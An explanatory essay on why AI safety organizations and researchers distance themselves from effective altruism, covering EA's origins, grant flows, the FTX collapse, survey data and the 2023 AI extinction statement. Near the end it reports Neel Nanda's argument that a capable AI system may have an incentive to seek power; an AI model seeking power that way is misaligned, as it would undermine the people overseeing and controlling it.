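# Why AI safety organizations and researchers distance themselves from effective altruism

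## Effective altruism and AI safety before November 2022

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and reason to find the ways of doing the most good, and act on them. It began between about 2009 and 2011, mostly among philosophers in Oxford and charity analysts in the United States. AI safety is research, policy work and advocacy meant to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence, including the loss of human control over it. Much of the AI safety field developed within EA during the 2010s and drew grants, recruits and part of its outlook from the movement. In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, founded by EA's most famous champion, Sam Bankman-Fried, collapsed. Many people and organizations in AI safety have since dropped the EA name, denied a connection, or described themselves as "EA-adjacent", meaning that they share ideas, friends or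 funders with EA but decline the label.

### The movement and its name

The moral argument behind EA predates the movement. In 1972, the Australian philosopher Peter Singer argued that if it is right to ruin one's clothes to save a drowning child, it is also right to give up larger comforts to save lives abroad, since distance makes no moral difference. An AFP explainer in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard (2026) traces EA from Singer to GiveWell, which Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left finance jobs to start in 2007. GiveWell estimates how much good a charity does with its money, while earlier raters looked at things like overhead and executive pay. In 2009, the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10 percent of their income to effective charities. 80,000 Hours followed in 2011, offering advice on choosing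 a career that does a lot of good.

The Oxford groups then needed a legal parent so that they could pay staff. According to MacAskill's *The Definition of Effective Altruism* (2019), seventeen people chose its name, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), by vote in December 2011. MacAskill thought the idea too abstract to catch on. In March 2012, in *A Name for a Movement?*, the blogger Jeff Kaufman was still asking what to call the movement and leaning towards "Smart Giving" or "Effective Giving". By February 2013 he had added that the community seemed to have standardized on "Effective Altruism". GiveWell was by then more than five years old, so some of the people who shaped the movement had worked for years before there was a label they could accept or refuse.

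CEA defines effective altruism as using evidence and reason to work out how to help others the most, and then acting on the answer. MacAskill took the lead in writing that definition, but his own is more exact and has two parts. The first is an intellectual project to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of resources, where "good" provisionally means wellbeing and everyone's wellbeing counts equally. The second is a practical project to use the answers to improve the world. He left out any duty to make sacrifices, partly because 80 percent of the community leaders who answered a 2015 survey wanted it left out.

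Defined in this way, EA is something people take part in, and the definition sets no threshold for taking part. EA has no membership roll, and the closest thing to one is MacAskill's list of those who formally endorsed CEA's definition and the values attached to it. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI and other large risks, endorsed them as an organization. Karnofsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety groups, endorsed them only as individuals. MacAskill doesn't explain the difference, but it means that by 2019 some leaders in the field had already separated their own allegiance from their employer's.

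Effective altruists have concentrated on global health and poverty, the welfare of farm animals, and global catastrophic risks, including those from AI. MacAskill credits the community with results in all three areas in 2016 alone: bednets that protected 6.5 million children from malaria, 360 million hens spared from cages, and "significant impetus" towards making technical AI safety a mainstream area of machine learning research. He is assessing a movement he helped found, and the claim about AI is much the hardest of the three to check.

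Two ideas explain why effective altruism, a charity movement, took up catastrophic risks. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Longtermism is the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority, because so many people may live in it. If, for illustration, a trillion people may yet be born, an action that cuts the chance of extinction by one in a million saves a million lives on average. Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who set out the best-known version of this reasoning, concluded that someone who wants to maximize expected good should simply minimize existential risk. Critics object to the inputs to such calculations. An Economist leader, which the Hindustan Times ran as *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea* (2026), argued that nobody can weigh such sums across the far future,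 and that even a small chance of extinction will outweigh the needs of people alive now.

### The rationalists next door

Concern about AI came into EA from the neighbouring rationalist community, which grew up around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and two blogs, *Overcoming Bias* and later *Less Wrong*. Contributors to the blogs wanted to reason more accurately, stated their beliefs as probabilities and argued at length about their own biases. Yudkowsky had been warning since the 2000s that a superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity. His organization, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (later MIRI), was mainly concerned with how to give a very powerful AI system objectives that match human values, which people in the field call the value alignment problem.

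Karnofsky met people from this circle in 2007. In a 2016 personal account, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*, he calls them "pre-effective-altruists", because the term did not exist yet and because altruism did not seem to him their main interest. They wrote mostly about rationality. Charity became a regular topic on *Less Wrong* only in 2010, with an essay on giving effectively and a contest for the best article on efficient charity.

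Rationalists share a way of thinking and effective altruists share a goal, and many people belong to both groups. But someone can give a tenth of their salary to malaria charities without having read Yudkowsky, or fear that AI might kill them and their children without having a view about the best use of charitable money. The critic Venkatesh Rao (2026), in *EA Safety*, calls such distinctions "scholastic" and treats philanthropy, rationalism, longtermism and AI safety as a single "EA formation". He has a point that the boundaries are porous, but the order of events matters when somebody disclaims EA. A person who learned to worry about AI from Yudkowsky in 2007 did not get the worry from effective altruism, even if they later called themselves an effective altruist.

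### How AI risk became an EA cause

Karnofsky's conversion is the best documented, and it was also the most consequential, because he went on to lead Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

Karnofsky was skeptical at first. In a 2010 post on the GiveWell blog, he called the risks and upsides of AI enormous but said the Singularity Institute was not a strong opportunity for donors. Coefficient Giving's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records that GiveWell staff discussed the subject in 2011 with people from the Institute and with Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder and one of its major donors. In 2012, Karnofsky published a long critique on *Less Wrong*. He wrote that the Institute's staff assumed advanced AI would act as an agent, pursuing goals on its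 own, and he thought it might as easily be a tool that informs people and leaves them to act. He also wrote that hardly anyone with relevant expertise endorsed the Institute's arguments, and he took that as a sign that experts had good counterarguments and weren't bothering to state them. Luke Muehlhauser, the Institute's director, read a draft and conceded much of it, especially about past organizational competence.

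Karnofsky changed his mind mostly because he found that the counterarguments did not exist. He moved to San Francisco in 2013, met people who worked in machine learning, and got the impression that their colleagues had never seriously considered the problem. In 2014 Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book-length case for the danger, which Karnofsky expected AI researchers to ignore or pan. Instead it won a good deal of praise, and Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, agreed that there was a value alignment problem. Karnofsky saw no AI researcher reply with anything like his own tool argument. A Future of Life Institute conference in early 2015 settled the matter for him. He concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise, and he knew of no one who had clearly thought harder about the question than Bostrom and the staff of MIRI.

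In 2016 Karnofsky announced in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that Open Philanthropy would make the subject a major priority. He estimated at least a 10 percent chance that "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did, would arrive within twenty years. He didn't rest the case on a tiny probability multiplied by a huge stake. He had always rejected that kind of argument, which he had heard from many of MIRI's supporters, and he came to see that MIRI's staff rejected it too.

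He had argued for relying on effective altruists because there were no outside experts, and he listed among his reservations the risk that he was in an "echo chamber" that reinforced his view. As a check, Open Philanthropy asked 35 AI researchers outside its network to talk, and 25 did. They included fewer strong sceptics than he had expected, but a few well-known researchers who might have been highly sceptical declined, so the sample was skewed towards his view.

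### Grants, recruits and offices

Karnofsky wrote in 2016 that only a few organizations focused on reducing AI risks and that most of them had connections to the EA community.

MIRI came to rely on one grantmaker, Open Philanthropy, which gave it $500,000 in 2016 despite what *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* later described as "strong reservations" about MIRI's research agenda. A three-year grant of $3.75 million followed in 2017, and *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* records another $2,652,500. Open Philanthropy lists its 2020 grant as $7,703,750, but Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)* lists $6,243,750; the larger sum may include another donor's money. The four grants total between $13 million and $15 million. The grant records also document a tie to effective altruism, since Open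 Philanthropy's "committee for effective altruism support" set the amounts in 2019 and 2020.

AI safety also found recruits through EA. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $150,000 for stipends of three to six months, so that programmers could leave their jobs and retrain for AI safety. 80,000 Hours gave career advice, and MacAskill counted thousands of people worldwide who had chosen their careers at least partly on EA grounds. More than a thousand people a year attended CEA's Effective Altruism Global conferences, and Russell and Elon Musk both spoke at the 2015 event in California. When Open Philanthropy gave CEA $7.5 million in February 2021, it listed the grant's purpose as growing the community of people who research humanity's long-run future. For Open Philanthropy, building up EA was partly a way to find people to work on catastrophic risk.

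Students also came into AI safety through EA. In August 2022, three months before FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy gave CEA $250,000 to rent and refurbish an office for the Harvard AI Safety Team, according to Longterm Wiki's *Centre for Effective Altruism — Harvard AI Safety Office*, a third-party copy of the grant record. A student who went there to learn about AI may well not have known that an EA funder had paid for the office through an EA charity.

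Not everyone in AI safety came through effective altruism. Many strong academics applied for the safety grants that the Future of Life Institute offered in 2015 with Open Philanthropy as co-funder, and Karnofsky noted how few people at the EA-linked organizations had substantial experience in mainstream AI research. Taking such a grant did not signal support for effective altruism. If a professor who took one says today that they are not an effective altruist, they are not publicly stepping away from the movement, because they were never part of it.

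Even insiders used the label loosely. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), Karnofsky wrote that he identified as part of the EA community. In the longer account from the same year, he placed himself among those sympathetic to its goals "but not tightly integrated". Both statements can be true, but a journalist could have used them to support opposite claims about whether he was an effective altruist.

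### Four kinds of tie

It helps, then, to ask what exactly connects an organization to EA. There are four kinds of tie, and each can change without the others:

- Name: the organization or its leaders call themselves effective altruists, or endorse the movement in public.
- Money: EA donors and grantmakers pay for its work.
- People: its staff, board and recruits come from the EA community.
- Ideas: it chooses and defends its projects by EA reasoning, such as impartial concern for everyone, expected-value estimates or longtermism.

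In a cosmetic rebranding, an organization changes its name but keeps the same funding, people and ideas. A hypothetical example is a charity called Lakeside AI Safety, which in 2021 describes itself on its website as an effective altruist organization. It gets 70 percent of its budget from Open Philanthropy, hires at Effective Altruism Global, and ranks projects by how much each one lowers the risk of extinction. In 2023 it renames itself the Lakeside Institute and removes the words "effective altruism" from its website, but keeps the same funder, staff and ranking of projects.

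Another hypothetical organization, Harrow Lab, loses its Open Philanthropy grant the same year and survives on a government contract. Its researchers still think that extinction matters more than anything else and choose their work accordingly. Someone who checked only the grant records would call Harrow independent of EA and Lakeside dependent on it, while someone who checked only the websites might well conclude the reverse.

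Different ties to effective altruism (EA) require different evidence. Public statements are enough to show whether a person or organization accepts the name, if they are dated and the speaker is clear, as when Soares signed for himself and not for MIRI. But statements are easy to make and withdraw, so they are weak evidence about the other ties. Money leaves better records, in grant databases and accounts, but it often passes through intermediaries, as it did on its way to the Harvard students, and a grant's importance is hard to judge without knowing what share of the budget it covers. Money from an EA funder also doesn't make the recipient an EA organization. According to the *Timeline of AI safety*, Open Philanthropy put up $55 million over five years in 2019 to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, but a visitor could not tell this from the center's name or stated subject.

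Career histories show personal ties between organizations. Daniel Dewey, who worked on AI grants at Open Philanthropy, had previously worked at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute and at the Future of Life Institute, and had been a research associate at MIRI. Such a history shows whom someone knows and perhaps whom they will hire, but not what they believe now. Surveys of the community provide only weak evidence of what people believe. The 2017 survey MacAskill cites had 1,843 respondents, all volunteers, and he warns that its results are only suggestive.

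The influence of effective altruism's ideas on an organization is the hardest connection to establish, because people can reach the same conclusion for different reasons. An organization's staff may fear a loss of human control over AI, but this doesn't show that effective altruism influenced them, since Russell and Yudkowsky both came to that fear without it. Better evidence is reasoning specific to EA, and the best is which projects an organization chooses when that reasoning and ordinary prudence would lead to different ones.

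One can test whether a rebranding is cosmetic by comparing all four ties before the announcement and again after enough time for the slower ones to change. MIRI's 2017 grant ran for three years, and an organization that sincerely wanted to leave its funder in the first year would still have had that funder's money in the third. Finding that a rebranding was cosmetic also doesn't prove bad faith. Lakeside's director might have dropped the label because half of her new hires had never used it, or because visitors kept asking her about other effective altruist causes, such as malaria nets.

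## The FTX collapse and the researchers who became "EA-adjacent"

Sam Bankman-Fried co-founded FTX in 2019, and at its height it was the second-largest cryptocurrency exchange in the world. He assured customers that their deposits were safe while he moved billions of dollars of their money to Alameda, a trading firm he controlled, and spent it on real estate, political contributions and investments. In November 2022 customers rushed to withdraw, FTX couldn't pay them, and the company went bankrupt. Customers lost about $8 billion, investors $1.7 billion and lenders $1.3 billion, according to the Associated Press in *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction* (2026). A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy in 2023. The next year a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit more than $11 billion, according to the US Department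 of Justice in *Samuel Bankman-Fried Sentenced to 25 Years in Prison*.

An appeals court upheld Bankman-Fried's conviction in June 2026. He had argued that his investments were sound and that everyone would have got their money back in time. The judges replied that he defrauded customers the moment he moved their money, however strongly he believed he might return it, as ABC News reported in *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court* (2026). His motives still mattered to effective altruists, because he had said publicly that he was making money in order to give it away, and someone who judges actions only by their expected good might decide that gambling with other people's deposits was worth it.

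Bankman-Fried had personal, ideological and financial ties to EA. MacAskill met him in 2012, when Bankman-Fried was a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and recommended "earning to give", or taking a highly paid job and donating much of the income. Bankman-Fried later called himself an effective altruist and promised to give away most of a fortune that Forbes once estimated at more than $26 billion. In 2022 alone he put over $130 million into the movement through the FTX Future Fund, which MacAskill advised and which made grants to projects meant to secure humanity's long-term future.

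After the collapse, the fund's whole team, including MacAskill, resigned and warned that the fund would probably be unable to pay many of the grants it had promised. People inside and outside the movement had long worried that someone might use EA ideas to excuse harm. In *A personal statement on FTX*, published within days of the collapse, MacAskill wrote that he had thought this unlikely and "was probably wrong".

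### The grantees

The Future Fund earmarked $30 million for AI safety, according to *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI*. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to keep advanced AI from acting against human interests, got $1.25 million, and Cornell University got $1.5 million for similar research. Another $6 million went to projects on the hazards of large language models, such as misinformation. (FTX's $500 million for the AI company Anthropic was an investment and not a grant.)

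The fund might never send a grantee the money it had promised, or FTX's lawyers might demand the return of money it had already sent. When a company goes bankrupt in the United States, the people winding it up can reclaim some of its earlier payments, in what is called a clawback, and share the money among its creditors. Charities are more exposed to this than ordinary suppliers because they didn't give the company anything of equal value in return. A researcher who took $40,000 in the spring of 2022 and spent it on rent while retraining could be asked to return all of it a year or two later.

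Several recipients of FTX money told journalists anonymously in 2022 that they feared such demands, and some did follow. In October 2023 FTX asked the bankruptcy court for a subpoena against the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit. Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023) reports that the sum at issue was at least $6.5 million, all of it from 2022. FTX wanted records of the payments and any contracts behind them.

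Most of the recovery happened without lawsuits. *FTX Examiner Report*, a post on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, quotes a court-appointed examiner's finding that FTX collected about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits without suing anyone. That is less than $1.4 million each on average. FTX's lawyers had concluded that the smallest donations would probably cost more to recover than they would bring in. But according to the post, many people with grants under $50,000 had received clawback letters anyway. It is unclear how much of the $70 million came from AI safety groups, since the nonprofits worked on many causes.

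These grantees lost an EA funder, but they had not distanced themselves from EA. The collapse also publicly linked them to a fraud, a link that every effective altruist now had to think about, including those who had never applied for FTX money.

### How many people dropped the name

The research organization Rethink Priorities was already running its regular EA Survey when FTX collapsed. In December 2022, it worked with CEA to add questions about the crisis, which 1,312 people answered. *FTX Community Response Survey Results* reports that 38 percent said they were now less likely to associate with EA in public. Fifty-eight percent said the crisis had given them concerns about the movement's central organizations, and 48 percent had concerns about those organizations' leaders. Only 25 percent had concerns about EA's principles or philosophy, and 66 percent said they had none.

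Satisfaction with the community fell slightly. Respondents rated it about half a point lower, on a ten-point scale, than they remembered it being before the crisis. People may remember the past as better than it was, but ratings given at the time also fell, from an average of 7.26 in 2020 to 6.95 among those who answered *EA Survey 2022* after the collapse. The most engaged members tend to fill in the survey early, which could produce a drop by itself, but Rethink Priorities found a decline at every level of engagement.

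A year later, Moss, Elsey and Sleegers surveyed 398 people between 11 December 2023 and 3 January 2024 for *Updates on Community Health Survey Results*. Thirty-one percent had stopped referring to "EA" while still promoting EA projects or ideas. Fifteen percent had stopped promoting EA temporarily and 6 percent permanently. Only 4 percent had stopped working on EA projects, and fewer than 3 percent had stopped donating. Average satisfaction had fallen to 6.77. Of those who gave reasons for their dissatisfaction, only 13 percent named FTX as a very important one. Complaints about leadership, diversity and the movement's choice of causes were all more common.

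By the 2024 survey the average had returned to 7.11, not significantly different from the 2020 figure. But 2,078 people took part, about 42 percent fewer than in 2022, and anyone who had left in disgust was unlikely to be among them. The survey also asked how comfortable people felt telling others about their involvement in EA. Slightly more than half chose an answer above the midpoint, but nobody had asked the question before the collapse, so there is no way to tell whether people had become less comfortable.

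There is little data here on AI safety staff. Rethink Priorities reaches respondents mostly through the movement's own channels, so it misses people who left and people who never belonged. It broke down the 2022 answers by age, gender, race, engagement and preferred cause, but not by occupation. The closest evidence is that respondents who prioritized longtermist causes, which include AI risk, were less likely than others to say they would distance themselves from EA. That doesn't fit the idea that AI people were the first to leave. But plenty of people who rank AI risk highly work in other fields, and someone at an AI company who deals with reporters has more to lose from the EA label than a software developer who donates to AI safety.

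The follow-up survey is also too small to help. If a fifth of its 398 respondents worked on AI safety, that would be about 80 people. Even if they were a random sample of the field, which they weren't, a result of 31 percent would have a margin of error of about 10 points either way.

### The argument that adjacency is trauma

By the spring of 2025, "EA-adjacent" was a familiar phrase and, in some circles, a joke. That April, a member of the movement started a debate on the EA Forum by arguing that the phrase was mostly a symptom of FTX. By this account, people who had happily called themselves effective altruists until November 2022 now called themselves adjacent or dodged the question. Few had changed their minds about the core ideas or about nearly all of their old friends, and they still worked on the same problems for the same reasons, as anyone who looked them up could see. The immediate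 examples were two well-known people at Anthropic whose answers to questions about EA had struck many readers as evasive.

The critic objected to people being vague when asked directly about EA, not to their leaving the Forum or making the case for AI safety without EA vocabulary. Someone who asks about your history with EA usually knows some of it already, so a vague answer won't fool them and makes the connection look worse than it is. A better answer would be a couple of sentences long, such as "I was involved for several years and still like many of the ideas. My present work is separate."

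The critic first offered some smaller explanations for why clever people would get this wrong. Many effective altruists went to university in the 2010s, when even a loose connection to a disgraced person could be dangerous. Some took advice from cautious communications staff. Others privately defined an effective altruist as, for example, a ruthless utilitarian who ignores every other consideration, and could sincerely say that they weren't one.

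But the critic thought trauma was the main reason. Early members had watched a student philosophy club grow into a movement with tens of thousands of people and more than $40 billion behind it. Then in two or three days they lost more than half the money, and newspapers around the world were calling their best-known donor a criminal. The critic compared them to a parent who loses a child in a car accident that was nobody's fault, then goes over every small decision and imagines everyone else is doing the same. Outsiders had barely heard of EA and were much more interested in Bankman-Fried's private life.

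The critic is right about the timing for many people, and the 31 percent who dropped the word but kept promoting the projects are close to the type the critic describes. The critic's explanation of their motives is harder to accept, because an outsider can't tell, even in an interview, whether someone avoids a word out of grief or calculation. The critic also concludes too quickly that people who do the same work have the same beliefs.

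The critic also makes an argument that doesn't depend on the psychology. If most people in AI safety have some visible history with EA, each of them gains a little by dropping the name but makes those who still use it look more eccentric, so people who leave quietly are free riding on those who stay.

### The reasons people give

People replying on the Forum, and others since, have given several reasons for dropping the label. These reasons would lead to different behaviour, so how people have acted is some evidence of which ones hold up.

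Fear of damage to their reputation is the reason people are least proud of for dropping the word "EA", and it has the best survey evidence. In comments under their report, Moss and colleagues noted that most of the changes people had made, such as avoiding events, were common only among those dissatisfied with the movement. The exception was dropping the word "EA", which satisfied people did too. Those who dropped it were somewhat less likely to have made the other changes. If disgust were the main cause, dissatisfied people would have dropped the word far more often than satisfied ones. It seems much more likely that people still agreed with EA but thought this was a bad time to say so. Some expected the embarrassment to pass, and one commenter compared this to cryptocurrency promoters going quiet whenever prices fall.

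Whether EA's reputation suffered depends on the audience. Most of the public had never heard of EA, and one effective altruist who thought the brand was badly hurt said the damage was among journalists and intellectuals. That group is small, but researchers who want press coverage, a university post or a hearing with officials need its good opinion. Organizations could have the same motive. *The Soul of EA is in Trouble*, an EA Forum post about the movement's growing emphasis on AI careers, acknowledges that some of the change might come from "wanting to cut ties with the past after FTX". Once EA had opponents in Washington, there were also political reasons for researchers and organizations to keep their distance.

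One commenter frankly described how these motives mix. They might call themselves adjacent because they saw the typical effective altruist as more hardcore than themselves, because they worried about future jobs, or because part of their mind was always tracking status. Afterwards they might tell themselves it was a strategic choice to help persuade somebody about AI safety. People who publicly explain why they dropped the label may therefore not know which motive led them to do it.

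A more respectable worry about appearances is that the label makes effective altruists seem like biased judges of evidence. One commenter compared this to baseball, where listeners discount a New York Yankees fan's prediction that the Yankees will win the World Series but might take it seriously from someone who merely follows the sport. The commenter suspected that some people call themselves politically independent for the same reason. An AI researcher who warns that AI could kill everyone might also avoid the label, so that no one can dismiss the warning as what effective altruists always say.

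This reason would hold even if FTX had never failed, and some people acted on it earlier. A commenter in Britain recalled that before 2020 many people who worked in EA areas, including the commenter, wouldn't call themselves effective altruists because the movement liked to describe EA as a question, not an identity. This suggests that not everyone who declines the label does so because of the collapse.

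Dropping the label for the sake of objectivity changes how biased someone appears without reducing their bias. Similarly, political scientists have found that most Americans who call themselves independent lean towards one party and usually vote for it. A researcher whose information and friends all come from EA will have much the same blind spots whatever they call themselves. Open Philanthropy's conversations with AI researchers outside its network were a better way to reduce bias.

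Others say the movement behaved badly and they no longer want to belong to it. In 2023, the press reported that people had warned EA leaders, including MacAskill, about Bankman-Fried years before the collapse. Some members felt betrayed whether the leaders had known something was wrong and kept quiet or had been poor judges of character. In Rethink Priorities' survey, 31 percent of respondents said they had substantially lost trust in EA's public figures.

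People can also drop the EA label over grievances unrelated to FTX. One commenter had been committed to EA since 2012 and talked about it in job applications. They stopped after complaining to CEA's staff about the politics of a blogger popular in the movement and getting what they thought was a feeble response. Another commenter objected that the complaint rested on mistakes about the blogger. The first answered that this didn't matter for explaining what had happened, since a person who feels let down will drop the label whether or not the feeling is fair. That is correct about the cause, but the fairness of the complaint still matters a good deal for how the movement should respond, because an apology would be the wrong response to a misunderstanding.

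People who leave because of the movement's conduct can be expected to do more than change what they call themselves, such as stop going to its conferences or look for a job elsewhere. Few people in the follow-up survey had done so, but those who had distanced themselves the most were the least likely to answer, so the survey probably undercounts this group.

A milder complaint is about culture. Someone who discovered EA well after the collapse and agreed with many of its principles said at their first meeting that they would never publicly call themselves an effective altruist. They expected people to picture someone who reads a lot of blog posts and works in tech or finance, when they would have meant a method for deciding where charitable money should go. Another commenter compared this to calling yourself a Christian to someone who has only ever met Mormons, which is true but gives the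 wrong idea.

### Changed beliefs and unchanged work

The best answer to the trauma argument came from a researcher on existential risk from AI who had once identified with EA and now said "EA-adjacent". The researcher wrote that the change came from philosophical disagreements with EA and had nothing to do with FTX or public relations. The critic replied that this could be a rationalization, since so many others were moving in the same direction, and asked what the disagreements were.

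The researcher then named four ideas they didn't accept: moral realism (the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them), utilitarianism, longtermism, and the idea that they should give everyone's welfare equal weight. They cared much more about people close to them than about strangers, and saw improving the world as something people do together for mutual benefit, not as a duty.

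These are real disagreements. MacAskill's definition includes equal concern for everyone's wellbeing, so a person who rejects it has a good reason not to use the name. Yet the researcher's beliefs changed a great deal while their job and donors stayed the same, which is unlikely according to the trauma argument. They thanked EA donors for supporting their research and said that the case for preventing an AI catastrophe didn't rest on EA's assumptions. This is one case, and people with a worked-out philosophy are more likely than others to write it up on a forum.

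People's beliefs can also diverge from EA's because the movement changes. One person who had joined when EA was almost entirely about global poverty wrote in 2025 that they no longer felt any affinity with it, because it had become mainly about AI. People at AI companies can disagree with the movement for a different reason. Many effective altruists think it's an open question whether anyone should be trying to build very powerful AI, while an employee of a company that is building it has in practice decided that someone should.

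Some researchers distance themselves from EA because they want others to judge them on their research. How good a reason this is depends on the kind of work. Other people can rerun an experiment on how a language model stores facts, so the author's views on EA make no difference. Readers of a forecast that AI has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe have to rely on the author's judgment, because they can't rerun the forecast, and it is reasonable for them to want to know which community shaped that judgment. A researcher who does both kinds of work can fairly leave EA out of the experimental papers, but not out of an answer to a journalist who asks where the forecast comes from.

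Neel Nanda, who in 2025 led a team at Google DeepMind that studies the inner workings of neural networks, kept the label. "I still identify as an effective altruist, not EA adjacent," he wrote during the debate, in a post he shared on the Forum. He took FTX as a reminder not to do "evil things for galaxy brained altruistic reasons", where "galaxy brained" is slang for reasoning so clever that it reaches a terrible conclusion. But he thought the fraud had no bearing on whether people should look for the most effective ways to do good and act on them. Another effective altruist replied that a few more people of high standing should say the same. Nanda was already well known for his research, so he was taking a smaller risk than a doctoral student with no publications would.

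## The 2023 extinction statement and the case without longtermism

If the case for preventing an AI catastrophe doesn't rest on effective altruism's assumptions, as the researcher with philosophical objections to EA claimed, then someone can leave the movement, or never join it, and still have good reason to work on AI safety. The best-known public warning that doesn't rely on those assumptions is a single 22-word sentence. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit whose donation records FTX's lawyers later sought, published it on 30 May 2023.

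Signatories of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The statement gives no probability, date, or policy, and it doesn't explain how AI might kill everyone or why extinction would be bad. A signatory might have been thinking of the trillions of people who could live in the far future, or of her own grandchildren.

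Signatories have to believe that the risk from AI is large enough to worry about, that people can reduce it, and that it belongs with pandemics and nuclear war, two dangers governments already spend money on. The last belief is a claim about priorities, which may sound like EA, but the signatories put AI "alongside" the other risks, not ahead of them. Governments were stockpiling vaccines and negotiating arms treaties long before effective altruism existed, mostly to protect people alive at the time.

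### Who signed and who paid

More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed the statement, Roose reported that day in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (2023). They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also pointed to signatures from the two computer scientists who wrote the standard AI textbook, professors from Chinese universities, a former president of Estonia, and specialists in pandemics, climate and nuclear technology. Meta's leaders didn't sign.

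Some signatories had EA ties. Stuart Russell, for example, had spoken at an EA conference in 2015. But most of the computer scientists became known for work outside EA, as did the environmental writer Bill McKibben and the Harvard constitutional lawyer Laurence Tribe. The list is good evidence that people from very different backgrounds could accept the statement, but not of how many experts did, because the Center published only the names of those who agreed.

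The *Los Angeles Times*, in *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023), raised the question of whether the warning was a marketing ploy. A company that tells the public its product could end the world is also telling investors that the product is powerful. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) lists the extinction story's value to companies among the things that complicate the debate. This is a fair worry about the executives, but it doesn't explain why retired professors signed, or why Meta's leaders, who had as much to sell as their rivals, did not.

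The Center's funding links it more directly to EA. Open Philanthropy recommended $5.16 million for the Center in November 2022, the month FTX collapsed, according to its *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* (2022). Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2023)* (2023) lists another $4,025,729 in April 2023, a month before the statement. Open Philanthropy also recommended $1.43 million for a fellowship for philosophers working on AI safety, a workshop and some competition prizes. Together with at least $6.5 million from FTX in 2022, these grants brought the Center's total from EA-linked donors to about $17 million.

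Open Philanthropy then began to end its funding of the Center for AI Safety. In October 2023 it gave the center an "exit grant" of $1.87 million, enough for about a year of work, according to Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Safety — Exit Grant (October 2023)* (2023), which copies the grant record.

The April 2023 grant record describes the Center's work as research, field-building and advocacy to reduce "existential risks" from AI. The Center's press release a month later listed the same three activities but gave its mission as reducing "societal-scale risk". "Existential risk" is Bostrom's term and is common in EA writing, while newspaper readers can understand "societal-scale risk" without knowing any philosophy. The wording may have changed only to suit the press. But "societal-scale risk" also covers harms short of extinction, and the Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, spoke in the release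 about misinformation and malicious use too.

EA money helps explain why a nonprofit had the staff to draft the statement and collect signatures. It doesn't explain why Hinton agreed with it. Critics can reasonably complain that a few donors chose which danger got a campaign, but they need an argument about AI to show that the danger is imaginary.

### The argument from present lives

People inside EA made the case without longtermism more than a year before the statement, and months before FTX collapsed. In February 2022, *Simplify EA pitches to holy shit x-risk* (Nanda, 2022) advised effective altruists to stop opening conversations with moral philosophy. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk.) Nanda had recently started work at Anthropic and said he was speaking only for himself. That April the blogger Scott Alexander gave similar advice in *"Long-termism" vs. "Existential Risk"* (2022),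 complaining that longtermism was taking over EA's branding and naming the FTX Future Fund as an example. Both wanted to bring more people in. So the habit of presenting AI risk without longtermism can't have begun as damage control after the scandal, although it became much more useful afterwards.

They argue that AI has a real chance of causing a catastrophe within current lifetimes, that people can lower this chance, and that ordinary concern for those alive today is reason enough to try.

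Nanda thought it was enough to believe that AI has at least a 1 percent chance of causing human extinction in his lifetime. His own estimate was between 10 and 20 percent. He reasoned that evolution produced human intelligence under tight constraints, such as the brain's energy use and the width of the birth canal, so engineers could plausibly build something better. To illustrate the danger of being the less intelligent species, he pointed out that gorillas survive mostly because humans want them to. Developers also find it very hard to specify the right objective for an AI system. A system that can plan, understands how power works, and outperforms people at important tasks may have an incentive to seek power, because power is useful for almost any objective.

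Alexander focused on how soon transformative AI might arrive. He cited a forecast by Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, of a 10 percent chance by 2031 and 50 percent by 2052. On those numbers, he wrote, anyone under about fifty might die of it along with everyone they know, so the argument did not need to start with the problems of people in the year 30,000.

These probabilities are the part of the argument that owes most to EA. Cotra worked for EA's main grantmaker, and Toby Ord, whose figure of 10 percent over a century is the most widely quoted, co-founded Giving What We Can. There is a figure from outside EA in a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, in which the median respondent gave a 5 percent chance that AI would cause extinction or permanently disempower humanity. But Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, warn that small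 changes in the wording of an earlier survey's questions shifted researchers' answers implausibly far. Someone who rejects every moral idea in EA can therefore still rely on effective altruists for the probability on which the argument depends.

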